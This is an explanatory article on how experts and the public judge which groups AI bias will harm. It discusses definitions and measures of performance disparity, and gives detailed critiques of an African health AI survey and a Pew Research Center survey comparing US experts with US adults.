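# How experts and the general public judge which groups AI bias will harm

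## What AI bias is and what surveys about it ask

AI bias is a systematic difference in how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system works for different groups of people, or in how it treats them. A voice assistant may mishear one accent more often than another. A program that ranks job applicants may put men above equally qualified women. Engineers can measure such differences, but someone first has to choose which groups to compare, which means guessing who is likely to be disadvantaged. Researchers have asked both experts and the public to make that guess. The two disagree, with experts seeing more bias in some studies and the public seeing more in others, depending on the question. Interpreting the results therefore requires attention to how each survey uses its terms and words its questions.

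The word "systematic" is central to the definition. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) contrast bias with random error, which may distort any single result but balances out on average. A voice assistant that occasionally mishears everybody is unreliable but not biased. In *Operationalising AI bias standards*, Smith (2023) gives a definition close to the one above: a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others.

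Neither definition mentions harm, and Schwartz and colleagues point out that some bias is deliberate and useful, as when an online shop's software favours a customer's known tastes. US courts instead distinguish disparate treatment (treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex) from disparate impact (a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages one group more than others). Schwartz and colleagues found that regulators and courts have no uniform way to measure impermissible bias. A survey respondent who sees the word "bias" without a definition could take it to mean inaccuracy, prejudice or illegal discrimination.

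An attribute is a characteristic that sorts people into groups, such as literacy, language, race, sex, age or income. Some papers call it an "axis of disparity". Naming an attribute does not identify which group is harmed, so a respondent can be right that age matters but wrong about whether a tool fails the old or the young.

### A performance disparity in numbers

A performance disparity is a measured difference between groups in a system's accuracy, error rate or quality of answers. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic tool on 1,000 city residents and 1,000 rural residents and checks each result against a specialist's diagnosis. The tool misdiagnoses 50 city residents and 80 rural residents.

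- Error rate, city: 50 / 1,000 = 5%
- Error rate, rural: 80 / 1,000 = 8%
- Difference: 8% − 5% = 3 percentage points
- Ratio: 8% / 5% = 1.6

Both summaries are correct, but "three points less accurate" seems modest, while "60% more errors" seems alarming. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If an update cuts the errors to 10 and 25, the difference falls from 3 points to 1.5, but the ratio rises from 1.6 to 2.5. Whether the disparity has shrunk then depends on which measure the hospital cares about.

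Chance also affects the measured gap. With 1,000 people per group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.2 points, so the true gap plausibly lies between 0.8 and 5.2 points. With only 100 people per group and the same error rates, the margin would be nearly 7 points, too wide for the hospital to tell a real disparity from chance.

An overall error rate can also hide a disparity completely. Suppose the tool tests equal numbers of city and rural residents, 100 people in each group have the disease, and the tool makes 50 errors in each group. Among city residents, it misses 10 sick people and raises 40 false alarms. Among rural residents, it misses 40 sick people and raises 10 false alarms. The error rates are identical, but the tool misses 10% of sick city residents and 40% of sick rural residents.

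Even a well-measured disparity is different from harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on testing language models (systems that generate text), includes a standard called capability fairness, under which performance should be equal across groups "or justifiably different". According to the paper, this kind of test is only indirectly related to real-world outcomes, though the differences might be expected to lead to harm later. In the invented hospital, harm would depend largely on whether a doctor looks at the rural patients after the tool has cleared them.

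### Unequal accuracy, stereotypes and unequal allocation

AI bias takes several forms, and people who agree that a system is biased may be thinking of different ones. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they found into quality-of-service harms, representational harms, allocative harms, harms to personal relations, and harms to society at large.

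Quality-of-service harm covers a system's lower accuracy for some groups and the consequences of it. Shelby and colleagues say it is especially likely when a system takes in faces, skin tones or voices. One example is a voice assistant that mishears a particular accent. The harm need not be dramatic. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) includes the extra effort some groups must make to get a system to work for them.

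Representational harm covers stereotyped or demeaning output. In one case from the review, an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately returned pictures of Black women. Because the bias involved both race and sex, an auditor who compared only Black people with white people, or only women with men, could have understated it.

In allocative harm, a system withholds opportunities, resources or information from some groups, for instance by wrongly refusing mortgages to applicants of colour.

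How these forms of harm relate is less settled. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats unequal allocation as a direct consequence of biased representation. That seems too strong, because the invented diagnostic tool deprives rural patients of treatment by missing their disease, which need not involve a stereotype. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* makes the weaker, more plausible claim that representational harms often contribute to allocative ones. The overlap complicates measurement, because gaps between groups in outcomes, errors and performance can signal all three kinds of harm, as *Measuring What Matters* (2025) found in a study of the measures researchers use to evaluate AI ethics.

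### Five ways to ask who will be harmed

"Who will AI bias harm?" sounds like one question, but researchers have put at least five different questions under that heading.

| Question | What one learns from an answer | What one does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI work differently for groups in a society? (a group-level question) | Which attributes the respondent connects with disparities | How large a disparity the respondent expects |
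| Will AI work better or worse for you? (a personal-level question) | Where respondents place themselves relative to others | What they expect for anybody else |
| How worried are you about AI bias? | How heavily the subject weighs on the respondent | How likely the respondent thinks it is, and for whom |
| How important is fairness beside other aims? | What the respondent would give up for fairness | Whether the respondent thinks present systems are unfair |
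| Is this output biased? | What a reader notices in one piece of output | How the system treats people over thousands of uses |

Group-level and personal-level questions are easy to confuse. In *Nteasee*, a study of AI for health in Africa, Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues (2025) asked experts group-level questions and the public personal-level ones. People who hold the same belief can give answers to the two kinds of question that look opposed. For example, a university graduate might believe that a health chatbot works well only for people who read well. Asked about herself, she says it will work better for her than for others, which sounds optimistic. A public health researcher with the same belief, asked about groups, names literacy as a likely source of bias, which sounds critical.

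People can worry a lot about something they think is unlikely, so a question about concern does not measure what they expect. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked US adults and AI experts how concerned they were about "bias in decisions made by AI", on a five-step scale from "extremely" to "not at all", for the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. The question did not define bias, so a respondent who feared that a hiring program would reject Black applicants could give the same answer as one who feared that its developers would overcorrect against white applicants. It also had no "not sure" option, so people who were unsure had to choose a level of concern or leave the answer blank. This probably matters more for the public than for experts. When asked whether AI was more likely to benefit or harm them personally, 33% of the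 public chose "not sure", compared with 9% of experts.

Surveys that ask how important fairness is make people weigh it against other values. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked participants to pick the five most important values from a list of twelve, rate single values in a described situation, and choose between two values in conflict, such as fairness and performance. The priority participants gave to fairness varied with the situation, so it should not be read as a fixed trait. They put performance first for a clinic's disease predictor and a film recommender, but fairness first for a bank's loan screening and targeted advertising.

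*From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study with AI practitioners, also objects that a survey of this type gives little insight into why people rank values as they do. Nor does such a survey identify people's fairness priorities, which are decisions about which attributes and groups to test, protect or correct for first. Someone can rank fairness above privacy without having made those decisions.

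The remaining approach is to show people some AI output and ask what is wrong with it. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) asked raters to read medical answers from Med-PaLM 2, a Google language model, and record whether the answers contained any of six forms of bias. These included inaccuracy for some groups, stereotypical language, and failure to mention causes of ill health outside a patient's control.

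If bias means a difference between groups, it is hard to judge from a single answer, because there is nothing to compare the answer with. For part of their study, Pfohl and colleagues therefore used pairs of questions that differed only in a detail such as the patient's race, gender or location, so that raters could compare the two answers. This design comes closest to the definition of AI bias, but it covers only the pairs that someone thought to write.

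### Who counts as an expert, and who as the public

In this literature, an expert is someone researchers recruited for their professional knowledge, which varies widely in kind. AI researchers know how systems learn and where they fail. Clinicians know patients and the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. Fairness specialists study group differences; in medicine these are health equity experts, who specialise in unfair and avoidable differences in health between groups. These experts can't be assumed to give the same answers, so Pfohl and colleagues treated physicians and health equity experts as separate groups of raters.

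Even the term "AI expert" is loosely defined. The Pew Research Center drew its experts from the authors and presenters at 21 conferences, including NeurIPS, a machine-learning research meeting; FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability; and industry events such as the AI Hardware and Edge AI Summit. Pew had email addresses for 7,933 people, and 1,013 of them, about one in eight, completed the survey. There is no census of AI experts to correct the sample against, so the results describe only those who replied. Jakesch and colleagues recruited 156 of their 175 AI practitioners through an open call on Twitter and the other 19 through mailing lists at a large technology company. People who volunteer for a survey about responsible AI may well care more about it than colleagues who don't.

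The lay public, meaning people recruited without regard to professional knowledge of AI or fairness, also comes in several versions.

A random national sample is the hardest to recruit. The Pew Research Center recruits its panel mainly by post from randomly chosen US addresses, and 5,410 adults took part in this survey, for a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. Of the panel members the Center invited, 91% responded. The response rate is 3% when it also counts people who had earlier declined to join the panel or had dropped out, and the Center weights the answers to make up for those who are missing.

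Online panels are a cheaper way to recruit respondents. Jakesch and colleagues recruited 743 people through the survey company Qualtrics, matched to the US census on gender, age, race, region and household income. Matching makes a panel resemble the country in those five respects, but not necessarily in others, such as familiarity with AI. Entry rules can narrow a panel further. In the African study, the "general population" consisted of people with at least a secondary education who could read technical English.

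Jakesch and colleagues surveyed a third group of 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Many had probably labelled data for training AI systems, so they are lay people only in a limited sense.

The choice among these samples can create or erase a gap. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, practitioners rated the importance of fairness about 0.06 lower than the census-matched sample did, after adjustment for scenario and background. The reference respondent scored 0.81 on the same scale. Crowdworkers also rated fairness 0.06 lower than the census-matched sample did. If the researchers had used crowdworkers to represent the public, as many studies do to save money, they would have found practically no difference between practitioners and the public on this measure.

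The make-up of the expert sample matters just as much. Among the AI experts surveyed by McClain and colleagues, 50% of the men but only 27% of the women thought that AI designers take women's experiences and views into account very or somewhat well. Men outnumbered women in the sample, so the figure for all experts was 44%, compared with 27% for the public. With equal numbers of men and women giving the same answers, the expert figure would have been 38.5%, and the gap between experts and the public would have been 11.5 points instead of 17.

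## The African health study that put attributes to experts and the public

For the Nteasee study, Asiedu and colleagues interviewed 50 experts and surveyed 672 members of the public about AI in African health care. The study is the most direct attempt to find out which attributes people expect to make AI work differently. Most of the experts expected an AI health tool to work differently for different groups of Africans, while most of the public expected it to work as well for them as for anybody else. Asiedu and colleagues describe this as a gap in perspectives, but the experts were asked about groups and the public about themselves, so both could be right.

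The same team, Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues, had already published part of the results in *The Case for Globalizing Fairness* in October 2024. That paper reports how answers varied by attribute, which the later paper shows mostly in charts.

### Where the list of attributes came from

The respondents rated a list of attributes, most of which came from an earlier proposal. In *Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning*, Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the standard measures of fairness in AI grew out of US anti-discrimination law, which focuses on attributes such as race and gender. They doubted that these would suit health care in Africa and proposed a longer list. Some of its attributes separate Africa from the West: colonial history, national income and country of origin. Others matter everywhere but take a different form in Africa, including ethnicity, language,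 religion, skin tone, literacy, disability and whether a person lives in the countryside or a city.

Race shows the problem with borrowing a list of attributes. About 80% of Africans are Black, and according to the proposal, most Africans identify by nationality or ethnic group instead of race. A Ghanaian hospital that compared its tool's accuracy by race would put nearly all its patients into one group and could miss a failure that affected speakers of one language.

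Colonial history is the least familiar entry. The authors argue for including it mainly because of its effects on money and data. Colonial rule left structural problems that still hold down national income, so governments have little to spend on research, and hospitals have few scanners and keep most patient records on paper. As a result, developers have little African data to train on. Foreign funders influence which diseases researchers study, and much of the software comes from rich countries whose patients differ from African patients. On this account, colonial history can distort every stage of a tool's development, from the choice of problem to its use in a clinic. The authors also cite scholars who count colonialism among the social determinants of health, which are the social conditions that affect people's health.

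This makes colonial history an odd attribute to list alongside sex or age. A hospital in Kenya can compare its tool's error rates for women and men, but it cannot compare patients with and without a colonial history, because practically all of them share one. Colonial history might explain why a tool works worse in Kenya than in Germany, or differently in former British and former French colonies, but not why it works differently for two Kenyans. National income has the same limitation, and this distinction between national and individual attributes matters for how the public answered.

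### Who took part

Asiedu and colleagues recruited the experts between October 2023 and January 2024 by emailing people in their networks and by posting in AI communities, in group chats and on social media such as LinkedIn. Of the 445 people who signed up, they chose 50 in five rounds, favouring people who had long experience, worked on Africa and lived there, and aiming for a balance of clinicians, public health researchers and AI researchers. The 50 were 12 AI specialists, 12 medical doctors, 7 people in public health and 19 in other parts of digital health. They were spread across 17 countries. Eleven lived outside Africa, in countries such as the United States and Germany, and none lived in Rwanda, one of the five countries in the public survey. Despite the preference for experience, 16 had worked in their field for five years or less.

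None of the 50 experts said they worked in responsible AI, the field concerned with AI fairness and safety, and the researchers did not select for it. So one cannot dismiss the experts' worries about bias as those of people who study bias for a living. But they volunteered for a long interview, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

The number of experts varies with the result. The main paper reports interviews with 50 people. The companion paper reports ratings of the attributes from 57 experts who filled in a questionnaire, and views on colonialism from 28 who were also interviewed.

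The survey company GutCheck surveyed the public online from 14 to 21 November 2023. It collected 169 responses in Nigeria, 128 in South Africa and 125 each in Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda. Respondents had to be adults with at least some familiarity with AI, in addition to meeting the requirements for education and technical English. GutCheck removed people who rushed through the questions or typed gibberish.

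The sample was very different from the population of the five countries. About 70% had a university degree, 87% were under 40 and 60% were men. More than half said they had read a lot about AI and used it. The authors give a margin of error of 3 to 4 percentage points for the whole sample and 7 to 8 for each country. Those figures assume random sampling, which the study did not use, and even a random sample of 125 people would have a margin of nearly 9 points. The percentages are best read as the views of young, educated, English-reading Africans who already knew something about AI.

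Google paid for the study, and everyone who wrote the main paper works there or used to. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in finding that Africans welcome it. The paper gives a great deal of space to the experts' criticisms, including suspicions that Western firms want African data for their own ends, so there is little sign that the researchers played down bad news. It is harder to tell from outside whether Google's interest affected which questions they asked.

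### One list, two questions

The experts rated how likely each attribute was to make an AI health tool "perform differently (be biased) for groups or sub-groups of people in Africa". The public answered a different question, "How do you believe an AI tool for health would perform for you". For each attribute, they could answer that the tool would perform better for them than for others, worse, or the same, or that the attribute was irrelevant.

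The two questions were about different people and also allowed different kinds of answers. Experts could say how likely a disparity was but not which group would be worse off, while members of the public could say whether they expected to gain or lose but not how sure they were. The public's question also didn't specify who the "others" were. Someone thinking about her literacy would probably compare herself with people in her own country, but someone thinking about the country she lives in could only compare herself with people elsewhere.

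Both groups received a definition of bias, unlike the respondents to the Pew Research Center's survey. The definition covered harmful results from faulty assumptions and, for health care, unequal treatment or outcomes caused by past inequality, poor data, or "differences in access, ability to use or effectiveness". The public doubted this definition more than any other they read, although about four in five still agreed with it.

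The definition covers much more than disparities in performance. A chatbot that gives excellent answers to everyone who uses it could still count as biased, because people who cannot read or have no internet connection get nothing from it. Some respondents clearly thought of bias this way. A Nigerian man in his thirties wrote that people in rural areas might lack the infrastructure to use an AI tool at all. This may partly explain why literacy and rural location are prominent in the results.

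### What the two groups expected

The companion paper gives the range of answers across attributes, along with the attributes at the top and bottom of each group's ranking.

| | Experts (57) | Public (672) |
|---|---|---|
| What the percentage counts | Rated the attribute very or extremely likely to make a tool perform differently | Expected the attribute to make a tool perform better or worse for them |
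| Range across attributes | 52% to 90% | 18% to 36% |
| Top five | Literacy and education, national income, language, rural or urban location, race | Literacy and education, rural or urban location, national income, disability, country of residence |
| Lowest | Sexual orientation and religion | Sexual orientation and religion |

Experts and the public ranked the attributes similarly, though their levels were far apart. Literacy topped both lists, and the two groups agreed about the bottom. They shared three of their top five attributes; the other two were language and race for experts, and disability and country of residence for the public. A hospital deciding which attributes to test first would get fairly similar advice from either group.

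The experts' overall result is less clear than it seems because the main paper words it in two ways. In the discussion, Asiedu and colleagues write that the experts considered all the attributes likely to produce disparities. In the appendix, they write that 71% of experts "indicated that all demographics were likely or very likely" to do so. Taken literally, this would mean that every attribute scored at least 71%, but the lowest score in the companion paper is 52%. Unless the two papers used different cutoffs on the scale, the 71% is more plausibly an average over the attributes. The wording in the discussion also hides the variation in the ratings, since nearly half of the experts did not choose "very likely" for the attribute that worried them least.

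According to the companion paper, none of the attributes received an "unlikely" from the experts. That is striking agreement on a list that runs from literacy to sexual orientation, but it limits how useful the ratings are. If a developer can test a tool on only three attributes, knowing that all of them matter is little help in choosing. The order is more useful, and the gap is substantial, from roughly 51 of the 57 experts for the top attribute to 30 for the bottom one.

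In the interviews, a Zimbabwean doctor said that a tool trained on European or American patients would have learned relationships between diseases that might not hold in Zambia or Nigeria. A Tanzanian public health researcher pointed out that Kenyans and Ugandans pronounce English differently, which matters for a chatbot that takes spoken input. African data would not necessarily solve the problem. A Nigerian public health researcher expected tools to favour the experience of populous countries such as Nigeria and Ethiopia over that of smaller ones.

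An expert can expect a tool to work differently for a group and still expect it to help that group. Several experts cited the same attributes as reasons for hope. A Ghanaian doctor thought software that handles spoken African languages could serve people who cannot read or write. A Nigerian doctor suggested that an anonymous chatbot might help people whom stigma keeps away from clinics, such as sexual minorities. The rating question did not capture these expected benefits, so the range of 52% to 90% does not show how many experts expected AI to do more harm than good.

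### Better at home, worse abroad

Among members of the public who expected a difference, the direction depended on the attribute. In the main paper, 32% expected their literacy and education to make an AI health tool work better for them. The 36% at the upper end of the range is presumably the figure for literacy, which topped the public's ranking, so only about 4% would have expected their literacy to make the tool work worse. This expectation is reasonable in a sample where most people have degrees. It also fits the experts' view that literacy matters, and in the companion paper Asiedu and colleagues take it as a sign that people without literacy or education could face bias.

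The attributes that people most often expected to make a tool work worse for them were country of residence, country of birth, race and colonial history. In the companion paper, colonial history was the most common of these. Respondents share most of these attributes with their compatriots, and the attributes set Africans apart from people in Europe or America. So the minority who expected a difference seem to have thought that tools would work better for them than for their neighbours because they were educated, but worse than for foreigners because they were African. The papers do not report whether the same individuals held both views.

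South Africans were the most likely to expect worse performance. The authors suggest that the country's racial diversity and the memory of apartheid may explain this. It is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it.

The researchers asked experts and the public one identical question, which was to write down what kinds of people an AI health tool in Africa would perform differently for. They told both groups to think of anyone, whether or not they belonged to the same group themselves. The answers would have allowed the cleanest comparison in the study, but the companion paper presents only selected quotations and, for the public, a word cloud, without counting how many people mentioned each group.

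The quotations from the two groups are hard to tell apart. A Ghanaian man expected tools to work worse for Africans in general and worse still for those in remote areas. The Nigerian man who mentioned infrastructure also listed people with low literacy, speakers of minority languages and people with disabilities. A Nigerian public health researcher, answering as an expert, named speakers of minor languages, women, marginalised ethnic groups and people with darker skin. A few chosen quotations can't show how common such answers were, but some lay respondents plainly thought that AI would treat groups differently, which the headline result for the public does not show.

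Answers to the open question also included groups that have no entry of their own on the list. A policy maker from Malawi named people with albinism, pregnant women, refugees and prisoners. The authors acknowledge that a fixed list may keep new attributes from emerging, though they say no others stood out as themes in their analysis.

### AI and colonialism

Experts and the public in the study differed most over colonialism. In the companion paper, 16 of 28 experts (57%) said the history of colonialism affects the use of AI in former colonies, 10 said it does not, and 2 said maybe. Among the public, 9% saw a definite connection between AI and colonialism, 36% saw a possible one, and 55% saw none.

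The authors' chart compares 57% of experts with 9% of the public, which overstates the difference because the public could also answer "maybe", and more than a third did. Overall, 64% of experts and 45% of the public saw at least a possible connection. An interviewer introduced the subject to the experts by mentioning arguments that colonial history still poses a challenge for African countries, then asked about health care in particular, whereas the public got a short multiple-choice question about AI in general. There were also only 28 experts, so each one accounts for almost 4 percentage points.

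Some of the experts who saw a connection said that colonial rule had kept their countries poor and dependent, so foreign companies decide which AI tools get built. Others pointed to divisions within countries. One said that colonial powers had favoured five or six of Zambia's 72 tribes, and that the regions they favoured are still better educated and more ready for new technology. A public health specialist expected English-speaking countries such as Nigeria and Kenya to advance faster than French-speaking Senegal and Ivory Coast. These last two accounts suggest that the effects of colonial history could be measured as gaps between ethnic groups or between countries with different official languages.

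Experts who disagreed gave different reasons. An Ethiopian researcher saw no effect because no colonial power had ruled Ethiopia. A Ghanaian machine learning researcher blamed poor leadership and corruption instead, and a Kenyan public health worker said colonialism was too long ago to matter.

In the main survey, 66% of the public thought AI likely to empower rich countries at the expense of those in Africa, but 55% saw no connection between AI and colonialism. At least 21% of respondents must therefore have expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries without regarding this as colonialism. Part of the public's apparent disagreement with the experts may be about the meaning of "colonialism".

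In South Africa, 61% saw at least a possible connection between AI and colonialism, compared with about 41% in the other four countries combined.

### Trust, concern and less accurate tools

The public viewed AI in general favorably. Between 74% and 78% said they were likely to trust a diagnosis or other health intervention that involved AI, depending on whether they were asked about "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". Nearly everyone (98%) saw at least some benefit for their country, and 72% expected AI to be a force for health empowerment there.

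Yet 89% also expressed some concern about AI in health care, and 47% were at least moderately concerned. These numbers are less contradictory than they sound because each answer option paired a level of concern with a judgement about benefits. The roughly 42% who said they were slightly concerned also had to agree that AI had more benefits than harms. Those who chose the middle option accepted that the benefits might balance the harms. Respondents could report no concern only by saying that AI brought nothing but benefits. Many of the "concerned" respondents therefore approved of AI but thought it could cause some harm.

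Asiedu and colleagues then told respondents that an imaginary health adviser called Kasa was less accurate for certain groups of people. The paper reports that 33% would still use it, 35% might and 31% would not. This is the study's best evidence on how much the public cares about a known disparity, but the questionnaire in the appendix does not quite support the paper's reading. It asked whether the news would change the respondent's earlier answer about using Kasa, with the options yes, no and maybe. Somebody who had never wanted to use Kasa could answer no, and somebody who answered yes might have become more hesitant but still been willing to use it. It is safer to say that about a third would not change their earlier answer, a third might and a third would.

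The question also did not say which groups Kasa served badly, so respondents had a selfish reason to avoid the tool only if they assumed they belonged to one of them. Otherwise, they could object only on behalf of others. Most respondents expected AI to work as well for them as for anybody else, so some of the 31% were probably objecting for the sake of others, but the data are not enough to tell how many.

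The researchers asked the clinicians among the experts to imagine a diagnostic program from another country that had three known weaknesses. It worked best with a patient's past health records, its developers had trained it on images from a different scanner, and it performed worse for African Americans. Nine clinicians said the last weakness would affect their decision about using it most, many of them because they considered their patients demographically and genetically similar to African Americans. Four named the need for past records, which many African hospitals keep only on paper. The different scanner worried them least. Most would still have used the program, but cautiously, after checking it on their own patients or only for routine cases.

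The clinicians' inference from African Americans to African patients is natural, but it holds only for some causes of a disparity. In their 2023 proposal, Asiedu and colleagues describe a US program that gave sicker Black patients too low a priority because it used a faulty measure of cost, which reproduced social and economic inequality in the United States. Genetic similarity to African Americans would not expose patients in Ghana to that fault. A program that reads dark skin poorly because its developers used mostly images of pale skin would probably fail in both countries. Asiedu and colleagues also caution that a model that works equally well across races in the United States may not do so elsewhere, because the underlying causes can differ. For the same reason, a model that works unequally in the United States may not show the same disparity elsewhere, so the clinicians' plan to test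 the program locally was sounder than their reason for it.

### Did the experts know what the public thinks?

Many of the experts expected widespread mistrust of AI among other Africans, which they traced to colonialism, past exploitation and misunderstanding of the technology. A Nigerian doctor said people view things from the Global North with great scepticism, and a Tanzanian researcher thought some would see AI as a continuation of foreign control.

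The main survey included a small experiment. All respondents read about a company that wanted health data from their country to improve a chatbot. The company would publish the data but could also make money from them and pass them to third parties such as insurers. For about half the respondents, chosen at random, the company was HealthMax International, based in the United States, and for the rest it was HealthMax Afrique, based in their own country.

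The company's origin made little difference. Ratings were favourable in both versions, and positive ratings were on average 5% higher for the local company. The main exception was privacy, where 56% rated the concerns as high or very high for the American company and 46% did so for the local one, a statistically significant difference. Responses on exploitation and data colonialism did not differ significantly between the two versions.

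So the experts seem to have overestimated how suspicious these respondents would be. But they may have been thinking of rural or less educated people, whom the survey left out. The United States also never ruled any of the five countries, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people would react to a company from Britain, France or Belgium.

The survey also asked about a chatbot's answers to a patient with a fever, headache and vomiting. When the patient added that she was a Muslim woman in a village, the chatbot also suggested that she seek spiritual guidance from her imam. Some readers might call that considerate, others a stereotype. Of the respondents, 45% found the added information on gender and religion very helpful and 16% found it unhelpful. The researchers asked only whether the answer was helpful, not whether it was biased, so the result does not show that the public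 overlooked a bias that experts would have caught.

### How the authors explain the gap

Asiedu and colleagues draw two lessons from the contrast between experts and the public. They think that the public needs to learn more about how AI can fail and whom it can harm. They also think that developers and policy makers have been too quick to assume that ordinary Africans share experts' ideas about fairness, data colonialism and foreign technology, and they call for local people to help design AI tools. The first lesson implies that the public lacks knowledge, while the second implies that the two groups legitimately disagree. Both may be true of different questions, but the study does not separate them, for example by testing whether respondents who knew more about AI bias answered more like the experts.

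The companion paper offers two possible explanations for the gap between experts and the public on colonialism. Interviewers could follow up on an expert's answer and draw out a more considered view, whereas the public answered a questionnaire. Experts were also more likely to have come across the academic debate about colonialism in global health and AI. Both explanations are plausible, and the first is a reason to distrust the size of the gap, so Asiedu and colleagues plan to interview members of the public as well.

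Neither explanation fits the main result about attributes, since the experts rated those in a questionnaire too. An obvious possible explanation for that result is the difference between asking about groups and asking about oneself, but the authors write that the public's answers "conflicted with expert responses" without discussing the wording of the questions.

The authors acknowledge that their public sample excluded people with little education and many in rural areas, whom they describe as the most marginalised, because the questions were technical and in English. Both groups of respondents ranked literacy and rural location among the attributes most likely to matter, so the survey left out many of the people whom AI was most likely to serve badly. Including them could have changed the result in either direction, because they might have expected AI to work worse for them or known too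 little about it to expect anything. The authors recommend spoken, face-to-face surveys in local languages to find out.

They also recommend checking opinions against evidence of how AI health tools perform for different groups, which they did not collect. The survey's age is another limitation. Respondents answered in late 2023 and early 2024, when chatbots were new to most people, and three years of rapid progress and growing use may have changed what both groups would say.

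## Other surveys that compare experts with the public

In the African health study, experts and the public mostly answered different questions. Three surveys from the United States and Germany used the same questions for both groups, so their answers are easier to compare. In all three, the experts were less worried about AI than the public, but bias or fairness ranked higher among the experts' concerns than among the public's. None of the surveys included questions about literacy or language, which experts in Africa had rated among the most likely sources of bias, and only one covered specific groups of people.

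### Equal concern about bias

McClain and colleagues surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. In each group, 55% were extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI, 30% were somewhat concerned, 11% were not too concerned and 3% were not at all concerned. The public was slightly more likely than the experts to be extremely concerned (29% against 23%).

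The experts and the public rarely agreed this closely on other questions. Among the public, 51% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. The public was also more likely to be highly concerned about job loss (56% against 25%) and the loss of human connection (57% against 37%). Bias ranked last of the seven worries among the public, just behind job loss, and fourth among the experts, behind inaccurate information, impersonation and the misuse of personal data. The experts were therefore concerned about bias despite their generally favorable view of AI, whereas the public distrusted AI more broadly and had many other worries about it.

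Rossi (2026) reports in *When experts and the public see AI differently* that the 2026 AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University, takes its comparison of expert and public optimism from this same survey. The Index therefore does not independently confirm the survey's results. The answers also date from a time when only a third of US adults had ever used a chatbot, compared with 98% of the experts.

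### Whose views AI designers take into account

McClain and colleagues asked how well the people who design AI programs take into account the experiences and views of six groups: men, women, and White, Black, Hispanic and Asian adults. Respondents could answer "very well", "somewhat well", "not too well", "not at all well" or "not sure". This was the closest the researchers came to asking which groups AI would treat unfairly, which they did not ask.

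Many members of the public chose "not sure", which makes the published percentages hard to compare, so the last two columns of the table leave those people out. For example, 19% of the public answered "well" for Black adults and 38% answered "not well", so the share answering "well" among people with an opinion is 19 / (19 + 38) = 33%.

| Whose views | Public: well / not well / not sure (%) | Experts: well / not well / not sure (%) | Public with an opinion: well | Experts with an opinion: well |
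|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 42 / 21 / 37 | 75 / 8 / 15 | 67% | 90% |
| White adults | 40 / 20 / 39 | 73 / 7 / 18 | 67% | 91% |
| Asian adults | 25 / 30 / 44 | 50 / 28 / 19 | 45% | 64% |
| Women | 27 / 35 / 38 | 44 / 38 / 17 | 44% | 54% |
| Black adults | 19 / 38 / 42 | 27 / 52 / 20 | 33% | 34% |
| Hispanic adults | 17 / 39 / 44 | 25 / 52 / 21 | 30% | 32% |

In the published figures, experts appear more satisfied than the public with designers, whichever group the question was about. Experts were 8 points more likely than the public to say that designers take Black adults' views into account well, but also 14 points more likely to say that designers do so badly. Quoting only one of these figures could make experts seem either complacent or alarmed. Experts were more likely to give both answers because the public was more than twice as likely to be unsure.

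Excluding respondents who answered "not sure" shrinks the gap between experts and the public from 8 points to 1 for Black adults and from 8 to 2 for Hispanic adults. The recalculated percentages may be off by a point or so because the published ones are whole numbers, so gaps this small amount to agreement. The gap falls from 17 points to 10 for women, from 25 to 19 for Asian adults, and from 33 to about 24 for both men and White adults. "Not sure" answers therefore account for most of the gap for Black and Hispanic adults, but less than half of it for the other groups.

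Among people with an opinion, experts and the public had about the same view of how well designers consider Black and Hispanic adults. Experts differed mainly in thinking that designers consider men and White adults very well. This matters because AI bias is a difference between groups. Among people with an opinion, the gap between the figures for White and Black adults is 57 points for experts and 33 for the public. In the published figures, which include people who were unsure, it is 46 and 21. Experts saw much more inequality in both cases, and leaving out the unsure hardly changes the difference between experts and the public.

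The recalculation assumes that unsure people would have divided like everybody else if pressed, but they might not have. The share of the public answering "well" about Black adults would have been 61% if all the unsure had chosen that answer, and would have stayed at 19% if they had all chosen "not well". Older people were also more likely to be unsure, at 42% to 48% of those aged 65 and over, depending on the group in question, compared with 31% to 40% of those under 30. Leaving out the unsure therefore gives more weight to younger adults, who thought better of AI designers.

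Most people have never met an AI designer, so "not sure" is a sensible answer. Many of the experts were too close to the subject, because they were judging their own colleagues or themselves.

A designer's attention to a group also doesn't guarantee that a system will work well for it. One expert told the interviewers that bias comes mostly from training data scraped from the internet, which over-represents wealthy Western countries. The expert called it a misconception that a "malicious computer scientist" puts racism and sexism into a model. If that is right, a design team could listen carefully to Black users and still release a system that serves them badly.

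The Pew Research Center had asked the public the same question in November 2021. By August 2024, the share answering "well" had fallen by 6 to 9 points for all six groups, while the share who were unsure had barely changed. The difference between men and women was 15 points in both years, so the public had become more critical of AI designers but didn't see them as more one-sided.

### Women, men and ethnic groups

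Female experts saw far more inequality than male experts in whose views AI designers consider. Among female experts, 86% thought designers take men's views into account well and 27% thought so about women's views, a difference of 59 points. Among male experts, the figures were 73% and 50%, a difference of 23 points. Female experts were also more critical about other groups. For example, 17% of them thought designers take Black adults' views into account well, compared with 30% of male experts.

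Female experts were more critical than the public as a whole, although 27% of each group said that designers take women's views into account well. Only 9% of the female experts were unsure, and 64% said that designers do this badly, compared with 35% of the public. Among people with an opinion, 30% of female experts and 44% of the public answered "well".

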